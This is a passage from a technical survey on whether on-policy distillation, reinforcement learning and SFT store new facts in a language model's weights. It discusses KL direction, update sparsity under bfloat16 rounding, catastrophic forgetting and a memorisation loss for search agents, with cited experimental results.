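$$\text{push}_{\text{forward}} = q - p, \qquad \text{push}_{\text{reverse}} = p\,(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

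The second formula assumes that both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. It has the form $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$ from the analysis of rewards, but replaces each reward with the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The next table uses $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.98$.

| Objective | Upward push on "1987" |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, averaged over samples | 0.001 |
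| Reverse KL | 0.011 |
| Forward KL | 0.979 |
| SFT | 0.999 |

Reverse KL gives a signal at every position, but its push on the unknown year is only about eleven times as strong as that of a right-or-wrong reward and about one-ninetieth as strong as that of forward KL. On-policy distillation with reverse KL should store facts well if the main obstacle is the shortage of bits, but badly if it is the factor $p$, in which case switching to forward KL should fix the problem.

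Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, tested forward and reverse KL, each with text written by the student and with text written by the teacher. In one experiment, only the teacher could read a document listing 64 names, each with a random code. The student learned the codes more slowly with reverse KL than with forward KL, whichever model wrote the text. In the easiest case, both forward-KL runs levelled off within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL runs were still improving when training stopped at step 400.

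They also used twenty biomedical articles, training a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about each one. The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer among up to five answers, so a correct first answer counts 1 and a correct second answer counts 0.5. Before this training, the model scored 0.151 without the article and 0.748 with it.

| Who wrote the training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
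|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Changing the direction of the KL changed the score by 0.126 to 0.154, while changing whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers changed it by only 0.014. SFT on a fixed set of the teacher's answers scored 0.446, about the same as on-policy training with forward KL. Training on the student's own samples can therefore store facts about as well as SFT does, at least when the answers are short, provided that the objective produces large updates on tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

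Long answers are a problem for on-policy training even with forward KL. If a code is ABCD and the student writes X first, the rest of the rollout follows X, so the student gets no practice at continuing from A. It has to learn the first symbol before it can start on the second. In two tests with codes of nearly equal total difficulty, on-policy forward KL learned the 23-token codes, but its recall collapsed on the 64-token codes. Training on the teacher's text still worked well at 64 tokens. This limit would matter little for a founding year, which is only a few tokens long, but it could matter for an address or a chemical procedure.

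Also, only a few positions matter. Cho and colleagues' own method shifts both the sampling and the loss towards the teacher where the two models disagree most. When the teacher contributed 2 to 3 per cent of the sampling probability, the score on the biomedical articles rose from 0.324 to 0.444.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found much the same with a different kind of teacher. Tang and Yang created random tables that map two digits to a third, then fine-tuned the teacher on five tables the student had never seen, so the knowledge was in the teacher's weights and not in a document. Students trained with reverse KL correctly answered an average of 13.1 per cent of direct questions about those tables. A second teacher had learned to combine known tables in new ways, and its students reached 79.1 per cent on combinations that neither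 teacher nor student had seen in training.

Training with forward KL on student-written text raised recall of the new tables from 11.0 to 54.1 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 33.0 to 94.1 per cent in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Teacher-written text gave nearly the same scores, 54.1 and 93.0 per cent. Long rollouts did no harm, probably because each digit depends on the numbers being combined, not on the answer's earlier digits. The student could make a mistake in one step and still get a useful correction in the next.

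Their title overstates the result, because their own students learned some facts with reverse KL. Cho and colleagues' students more than doubled their score with it on the biomedical articles. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports much stronger fact learning from on-policy training, with 89 per cent strict accuracy when the teacher saw both the source text and a worked answer, and 75 per cent when it saw the text alone. Both KL directions reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly. Cho and colleagues stress that they compared learning within a fixed training budget, and a weak training signal can add up over a longer run.

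The ranking of the methods can also change when training continues on other facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts one after another, then tested the first nineteen. Accuracy after distillation on the student's own text was 31 per cent with reverse KL and 27 per cent with forward KL, compared with 13 per cent after distillation on the teacher's text. SFT on 24 varied examples of each fact did best, at 46 per cent. These scores depend on both how well the model learned each fact and how well it retained the fact through later training, so they don't contradict the slower learning under reverse KL. Variety may also have helped distillation on the student's own text, because the student wrote new answers at every step while the teacher's answers stayed fixed.

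Some developers who want facts in the weights add supervised targets instead of relying on the student's rollouts. *RoCo-ACE* (2026) adds a supervised loss on facts that are in a reference answer but missing from the student's rollout. *MixSD* (2026) builds its training text by mixing the model's predictions with and without the fact in view, so that the new fact is stated in wording the model was already likely to use. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a two-stage recipe from Thinking Machines Lab. Ordinary fine-tuning adds the new knowledge, and on-policy distillation from the earlier version of the model then restores behaviour that the fine-tuning damaged.

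All the document-based experiments hide the document from the student. If the student had the document in its context too, an identical teacher would make the same predictions, and both KL losses would be zero at every token at the start of training. Ordinary tool training is closer to that case because the search result stays in the student's context. A stronger teacher's predictions would still differ from the student's on wording or on what to search for next, but they would differ little on a year given in the search result.

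## Sparse weight changes and what they say about stored facts

Training stores facts by changing weights, so comparing a model's weights before and after training might show how much it has learned. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same at both points. It is usually much higher after reinforcement learning than after SFT, but this alone may not mean that reinforcement learning stores fewer facts.

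### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with the checkpoints they started from. The developers had used seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of each model's weights had not changed. Only four of the models had learned from their own rollouts, and their range was 68.5 to 86.0 per cent. After SFT, 6 to 15 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

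Nearly every matrix in the network had changed weights, and the changes had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank. Rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the rows of a matrix, so a rank-one change repeats a single pattern in every row, scaled up or down. High rank is weak evidence of a complicated change, though, because random changes scattered over a tenth of a large matrix would almost always have full rank.

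Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text, because a model needs little adjustment to fit text it already assigns a high probability. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference (68.8 per cent of weights were unchanged without it, 69.8 with it). If they are right, SFT on text close to the model's own should also change few weights. In their experiments, SFT of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90 per cent.

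Sparse weight changes don't require sparse rewards either. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, found that on-policy distillation also leaves most weights unchanged, even though it provides a training signal at every token. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, confirmed on newer models that reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, though many of their reinforcement-learning runs left fewer unchanged than those in the earlier comparison.

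| Training | Text | Weights unchanged (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and preference training | rollouts or familiar text | 68.5–96.0 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| SFT | other text | 6–15 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| SFT | model's own correct solutions | 69.4 and 91.2 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DPO | unfamiliar text | 6.8 and 7.7 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| On-policy distillation | model's own | 63.7–83.0 | Yu and colleagues |
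| SFT | fixed text | 3.1–29.0 | Yu and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | rollouts | 36.3–91.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
| SFT | fixed text | 0.6–18.8 | Zhu and colleagues |

The percentage of weights reported as unchanged depends on what counts as a change. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model trained with GRPO, Zhu and colleagues report 53.8 per cent and Yu and colleagues report 77.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues, like Mukherjee and colleagues, ignore any change of up to 0.00001, so they can miss real changes to very small weights. Zhu and colleagues use a threshold proportional to the weight's size.

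Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, derive a limit that helps explain why the text matters so much. For weight $i$, the expected gradient $g_i$ satisfies

$$|g_i| \le s\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weight affects the model's own output distribution. It doesn't depend on the training method, but $s$ does. For reinforcement learning, $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, while for SFT it grows as the training text becomes less likely under the model. Suppose the expert always writes "1987", the model gives that token probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for that year and 0 for any other. Their formulas then give

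$$s_{\text{SFT}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad s_{\text{RL}} = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

When the model copies the year with probability 0.98, the limits for the two methods are both about 0.14. When the model has no tool output and $p$ is 0.001, they are 31.6 and 0.03. The limits are therefore nearly equal for a fact copied from a tool, but differ about a thousandfold for a fact the model doesn't know.

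### One weight in bfloat16

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run and release language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how this rounding hides most of the changes reinforcement learning makes to the weights.

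A typical weight is about 0.01 in size. Between 1/128 and 1/64, bfloat16 can represent 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.000061 apart, and the closest to 0.01 is 0.010010. Rounding picks the nearest value, so an update changes the stored weight only if it exceeds half the gap, or about 0.00003.

Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. A step therefore moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. One step takes the weight from 0.010010 to 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010. The stored value changes only after about 11 steps in the same direction, when it jumps to 0.010071. Their rule of thumb, that bfloat16 cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, gives 13 steps.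 (The exact threshold lies between 1/512 and 1/256, depending on the weight.)

In the five models examined, roughly 95 to 98 per cent of weights were too large for a typical single step to change their stored values. About 99 per cent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the stored values did not change.

Whether these small steps are lost depends on the training software. It usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, called master weights, where the steps can accumulate, and rounds that copy to bfloat16 to run the model. If the software keeps only the bfloat16 copy, it loses each small step permanently. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), developers then need a higher learning rate to compensate.

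Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. Only 0.54 per cent of the master weights stayed the same from one update to the next, compared with 99.39 per cent of the bfloat16 weights. The unchanged share was 99.93 per cent in an 8-bit format and 97.57 per cent in a 16-bit format with finer steps. A run on agent tasks gave nearly the same result, with 0.32 per cent of master weights and 99.30 per cent of bfloat16 weights unchanged.

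Sparsity also depends on the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky tested rates from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and found that sparsity fell steadily as the rate rose. Even at the highest rate, more than 97 per cent of the bfloat16 weights were unchanged after 32 steps. They could not raise the rate much further because reinforcement learning became unstable. Zhu and colleagues report that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Both groups also cite an earlier experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which training entirely in 32 bits removed the sparsity without improving the model's performance.

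An SFT run with a higher learning rate tends to change more bfloat16 weights, even on the same text. Comparisons of released models do not control for this, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not have the full training settings for all the models they compared. A fair test would run SFT and RL from the same checkpoint, with the same learning rate and number of updates.

### What rounding leaves unexplained

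Hu and colleagues compared consecutive updates, whereas the figures in the table cover whole training runs, over which small steps can add up. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 400 steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.0004, easily enough to change a stored value near 0.01. If the direction varied at random, most steps would cancel, and the weight would typically end up only $\sqrt{400} = 20$ steps from where it started. That is a movement of 0.00002, which is too small to change the stored value.

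So a weight of this size that looks unchanged after a long run has probably not received a strong, consistent push. Longer training moves more weights past the threshold, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that sparsity declines as reinforcement learning continues. But Mukherjee and colleagues followed one long run in which sparsity levelled off at around 80 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that rounding exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to change certain weights. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 per cent, against 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The runs also tended not to change the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main patterns, which SFT tends to change. When the researchers scrambled the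 structure of some layers without altering what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

Agents trained to search the web showed the same avoidance, so it is relevant to tool training, but not to any particular fact a tool returned. If training on mathematics and training on code change many of the same weights, then which weights change depends mostly on the starting model.

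Work by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. Before any training, and without using rewards, they picked the 0.1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on those weights alone gave 85 per cent of the improvement from full training on a set of mathematics problems.

### How small a change can hold a fact

Even if the sparsity were entirely real, it would leave plenty of room for facts. If reinforcement learning changed only 5 per cent of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, that would still be 400 million weights. Suppose each recorded just one bit, by moving up or down. At 10 bits per founding year, they could in principle hold 40 million founding years. Training would never use the space that efficiently, but the number of changed weights is clearly not the limit. (The 26-byte adapter described earlier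 was small enough for capacity to matter.)

Model editing gives direct evidence that a small change can be enough. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a matrix $W$ in one feed-forward layer as a memory. A vector $k$ represents the subject, such as Quillmere Optics, and the matrix turns it into an output $Wk$ that affects what the model writes next. To insert a fact, ROME finds an output $v$ that would make the model write the desired answer, then changes the matrix to

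$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

Multiplying out gives $W'k = v$, so the edited matrix returns the new output for this subject. The vector $u$ is chosen to change the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. The added term has rank one because every row is a multiple of $u^\top$.

In GPT-2 XL, one of the models they edited, such a matrix has about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. An edit therefore leaves more than 99 per cent of the weights unchanged, making it a sparser update than any of the whole training runs in the table. The edit still changes which fact the model outputs, and someone who looked only at update sparsity would miss that change.

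ROME computes its weight change specifically to insert one fact, and nothing in ordinary training favors such a compact solution. It also matters which weights change. The small model that Kaplan and colleagues trained stored new facts mainly in its feed-forward layers, but reinforcement learning changes those layers too.

One result suggests that SFT puts more separate pieces of information into the weights. Yu and colleagues kept only the strongest 1 per cent of the directions in each matrix's change, then scaled the result back up to the original size. This preserved all of the gain from on-policy distillation on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but cut the SFT model's score to 1.7 per cent, far below the untrained model's 29.2. The SFT change evidently depended on many more directions. However, the rescaling enlarged the remaining SFT change more than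 the remaining distillation change, which could have damaged the SFT model, and the test involved no new facts.

High update sparsity is better evidence about the training text than about stored facts. It suggests that the model already assigned high probability to most of the text, and training on such text only weakly reinforces the facts in it. But sparsity is measured over the whole run, so the model could store a few hundred surprising names among millions of ordinary tokens without a visible change in sparsity.

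Small learning rates may reduce fact storage more directly. In the experiment with the invented software library, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced the SFT-like run's score by more than a third, but nowhere near to zero. Rounding could weaken storage further. A fact that appears in only a few rollouts may update most weights too few times to change their bfloat16 values, so the master weights could hold a weak association that the released copy mostly lacks.

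None of these sparsity studies tested whether the trained models could recall facts from their training text. A developer who still has the master weights could check this with little compute by giving both copies the closed-book question and comparing the probability each assigns to "1987".

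## Why reinforcement learning forgets less, and whether it also learns fewer facts

Training a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Several groups have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, even when both teach the new task equally well. If this is because reinforcement learning changes the model less, it might also store fewer new facts.

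### Forgetting at equal accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, one task at a time. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT imitated correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. For the language tasks, reinforcement learning used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

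A training run that changes a model less tends to both learn less and forget less, so one run of each method would not make a fair comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best old-task scores at a given accuracy on the new task. The learning rates overlapped, at 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' old-task scores barely changed. The SFT models lost old abilities on every task, most sharply on mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

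The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The most thorough test used a small image network, which could be trained hundreds of times. The network's old task was to recognise clothing. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 per cent. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71 per cent.

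In the digit task, the researchers also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. The amount of forgetting therefore seems to depend on which solution the model reaches, and SFT can reach one with little forgetting if it trains on suitable text.

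Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own current answers and learns from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. It caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT, while REINFORCE preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. On-policy data therefore explains the difference better than negative examples do.

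### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose $p$ is the model's current distribution over answers to a question, $S$ is the set of correct answers and $p(S)$ is their total probability. Any distribution $q$ that always gives a correct answer satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The first term is zero when $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$, where the correct answers keep their relative probabilities but are scaled up to sum to 1. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers produces this distribution, and a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward moves the model towards it.

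For example, a network might label an image of an even digit 4 with probability 0.40, 6 with probability 0.15 and 0 with probability 0.05, leaving 0.40 for odd labels. The nearest perfectly accurate solution raises the probabilities of the three even labels to about 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, which is a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.60$, or 0.51 nats, from the original network. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) One of the SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0. Matching it would increase the divergence to $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0 nats, without being any more accurate.

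Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated policy-gradient steps end at the nearest perfect solution the model can represent. They assume that the model's possible distributions form a mathematically convenient family, which they acknowledge is generally not true of neural networks. The proof also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from their forgetting rule. This probably matters little, since the direction used in the proof still explained 93 per cent of the variation in the digit task.

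### A weaker link with KL

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. SFT trained the models to imitate a 70-billion-parameter Llama. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points on that test but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

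Chen and colleagues also attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data. Plain REINFORCE, which uses no advantages, learned less than GRPO but forgot little in most cases. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval.

However, they found a looser relation between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three methods and three tasks. A straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the relation, because SFT's KL divergence ranged from 3 in one MMLU run to more than 1,200 in one Countdown run. But even within one task, a smaller KL divergence did not always mean less forgetting. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on the larger Llama's MMLU answers, its KL divergence was 48.4 and it lost 28.9 points on other tasks.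 When it was trained on its own correct answers, generated before training, its KL divergence was only 39.3 but it lost 34.6 points.

That last result also shows that training on text the model generated doesn't guarantee low forgetting. The text has to come from a recent version of the model. SFT on answers regenerated before each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting, and eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. SFT on the rollouts that GRPO had produced during its own training gained slightly less than GRPO and caused slightly more forgetting.

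Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated model that has one peak of probability for old behaviour and another for the new task. In most of their simulations, the equivalent of reinforcement learning moved the new-task peak and left the old one alone. When the new task lay far from anything the model already did, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning as well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for such two-peak models, that SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old peak completely. However, its version of reinforcement learning has a target that includes the old behaviour, so the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out.

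### Replications and the learning-rate objection

Other groups have reproduced some of these findings. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics moved a 1.5-billion-parameter model much further from its starting point than GRPO did, and caused more forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used the model itself, given extra information, as a teacher. SFT on this teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than on-policy training with the same kind of teacher.

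The relation between forgetting and KL divergence has held up less consistently. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned safety-trained models of several sizes on grade-school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness both fell as KL divergence grew, but larger models kept more of both. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that a model trained by reinforcement learning retained more than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns divergence on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points.

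How much a model forgets under SFT also depends on the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both imitated a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot far more broadly. The Qwen student beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training.

A more basic objection is that many SFT runs take larger steps. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) argues that SFT tends to overwrite earlier reinforcement learning because it changes the weights more, and suggests that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tested SFT with smaller steps by rerunning some of Chen and colleagues' experiments with lower learning rates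 and smaller batches. Each cell of the table gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
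| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU run and came close on its IFEval run, but GRPO still forgot less on the smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter IFEval run is the closest to a matched comparison, because both methods used a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 32, though only SFT's rate declined during training. In that run, forgetting was about equal, and GRPO gained three points more on the new task.

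The original settings are uncertain. Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Joshi and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT, following the released training script. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower rate for SFT on the model's own answers, which reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues tested only one GRPO configuration for each row of the table, so a tuned GRPO run might do better than the results shown.

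Models clearly forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT as many developers run it, but careful tuning can remove much of the difference. Tuning could also affect leakage, so if an SFT model recalls more tool-supplied facts than a GRPO model, the reason could be the learning rate rather than the training method.

### What the models forgot

The forgetting in these experiments had little to do with facts. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues used, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests in which the model writes its own answer, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests in which it chooses among fixed answers.

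After one SFT run on tool use, a model's instruction-following score fell from 73.3 to 40.1 per cent and its programming score from 64.0 to 47.4. Its score on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell only from 71.8 to 70.5. The model had mostly become worse at producing the kind of answer each test required. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities with multiple-choice questions, which would help separate lost knowledge from knowledge the model can no longer express.

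A high forgetting score therefore doesn't show that SFT overwrote many old facts, let alone that it wrote many new ones. MMLU gains from reinforcement learning are equally weak evidence of stored facts. Chen and colleagues tested on different questions from those in training, so the improvement could come from better reasoning or better use of existing knowledge.

### From old abilities to new facts

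A model can forget little and still store many new facts. There is some evidence that forgetting and learning are linked: Kaplan and colleagues' models lost known facts as they learned unknown ones, so a model that lost no old facts might have gained few new ones. But when they added a penalty on drift, it prevented most of the loss without preventing the learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* also reports that models trained on-policy learned new knowledge while forgetting substantially less than models trained with SFT.

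The reverse can happen too, as when DFT damaged general abilities about as much as plain SFT did but taught far fewer facts.

Low forgetting and poor fact learning may also have different causes. Clipping and negative advantages each stopped fact learning in *SE-BENCH*, but neither explains low forgetting. Models trained using REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward forgot little, even though that method has no negative advantages. Models in Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs also forgot little, even though they were updated immediately after sampling, so clipping had no effect. If these results carry over to tool training, a developer could change how many facts a model stores without changing how much it forgets.

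The argument about nearby solutions applies little to a copied fact, because it concerns the choice among several correct answers. The Quillmere question has one correct year. With the search result in the context, the model already writes "1987" with probability 0.98, and any method that makes it fully reliable has to raise that probability to 1. SFT may move the surrounding words further from the model's usual phrasing than RL does, but the correct year is the same for both.

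Reinforcement learning and supervised imitation can still differ in whether they mainly improve copying from the context or recall from the weights. A model that learned to copy and one that learned to recall could give identical outputs on every training prompt, and therefore have the same KL divergence on those prompts, but give very different closed-book answers.

The forgetting rule's KL divergence could easily miss a new fact, as a calculation shows. For simplicity, suppose every probability except that of "1987" changes by the same factor.

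| Prompt | Probability of "1987" before | After | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with the search result | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| Question alone | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Measuring KL divergence on the training task gives the figure in the first row, 0.04. That figure would be the same whether closed-book recall had risen to 30 per cent or stayed where it was, so low KL divergence on tool-using episodes does not show that the model stored no facts.

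Measuring KL divergence on closed-book questions would help, but an average can still hide individual facts. If the question about Quillmere Optics is one of 10,000 and the other answers don't change, it adds 0.000035 nats to the average. If the model learned a new fact for every question, each to a recall of 30 per cent, the average would still be only 0.35 nats. Chen and colleagues' smallest figure for GRPO is 0.4, so if they also used nats per answer, that much leakage would still count as a small change.

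Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use task doesn't fill this gap either, because they scored the models on the tool calls they wrote and didn't test recall of anything a tool had returned. They also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are essentially unchanged. This suggests that reinforcement learning left the broad organisation of the model's knowledge intact, but learning a single new fact, such as a founding year, would hardly affect this measure.

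### A direct test

A direct test would start from one model and a register of invented companies and their founding years, so that the facts are new to the model. Researchers would train one copy with GRPO, using the register as a tool, and a second to imitate a stronger model's episodes on the same questions. They would train a third copy by SFT on the rollouts from the GRPO run, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They would try several learning rates for each method, compare models that are equally accurate with the tool, and record how often each founding year appeared in the unmasked text.

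They would then remove the tool and ask about the companies in several new wordings. They would mainly measure the change in the log-probability of the correct year. Accuracy alone could easily miss a small leak, because with 1,000 companies and one answer each, a rise in recall from 1 to 2 per cent is less than two standard errors. Repeating the measurement on head offices that no episode restated, and on companies absent from training, would show how much of the change came from the restatement channel. They would need to test the model's old abilities separately.

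The third copy would help explain any difference between the first two. If it stored as few facts as the GRPO model, the more likely cause would be the wording of the rollouts. If it stored as many as the copy that imitated the stronger model, the more likely cause would be how GRPO weights the text.

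## Agents trained with tools and tested without them

Several groups have partly tested this by training an agent with a tool and then taking the tool away. One group also added a loss meant to make the agent remember what it found. But almost all the groups tested on new questions, so the facts the tool had returned in training could seldom help.

### A separate loss for memorising search results

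*R1-Searcher++* starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trains it to answer questions that need several linked facts from Wikipedia. After a short SFT stage on 805 correct episodes, reinforcement learning runs alongside a second loss. Whenever a rollout is correct, the researchers take the retrieved documents out of it and give them, with the question, to a separate rewriting model. That model writes out reasoning that reaches the answer without a search. If its answer is also correct, the reasoning joins a set $\mathcal{T}$, and the agent trains on it with

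$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{T}}\ \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid q,\, z_{<t})$$

Here $z$ is a piece of rewritten reasoning, $q$ is the question it answers and $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole set. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}$ is a clipped reinforcement-learning objective that leaves out the retrieved documents. The weight $\mu$ keeps the memorisation loss from dominating, which the researchers feared would teach the agent to ignore the search engine.

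The rewriting model can read "1987" in the company's record, but the agent has to produce it from the question alone, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}$ includes no documents. This is the same arrangement as closed SFT in the experiment with the invented software library. If the agent doesn't know the year, the push on its first mention is close to 1, compared with 0.02 for a copied year. (The agent can copy any later mention from its own reasoning.)

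There is good reason to expect this loss to store facts, but the researchers don't report a closed-book score for the trained agent. They tested the loss by removing it and measuring performance with search still on. For the scores in the table, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct.

| Version | Bamboogle, correct (%) | Searches per question | MuSiQue, correct (%) | Searches per question |
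|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |
| No memorisation loss | 57.2 | 1.84 | 29.4 | 2.09 |
| No reward for fewer searches | 56.8 | 1.91 | 32.4 | 2.37 |
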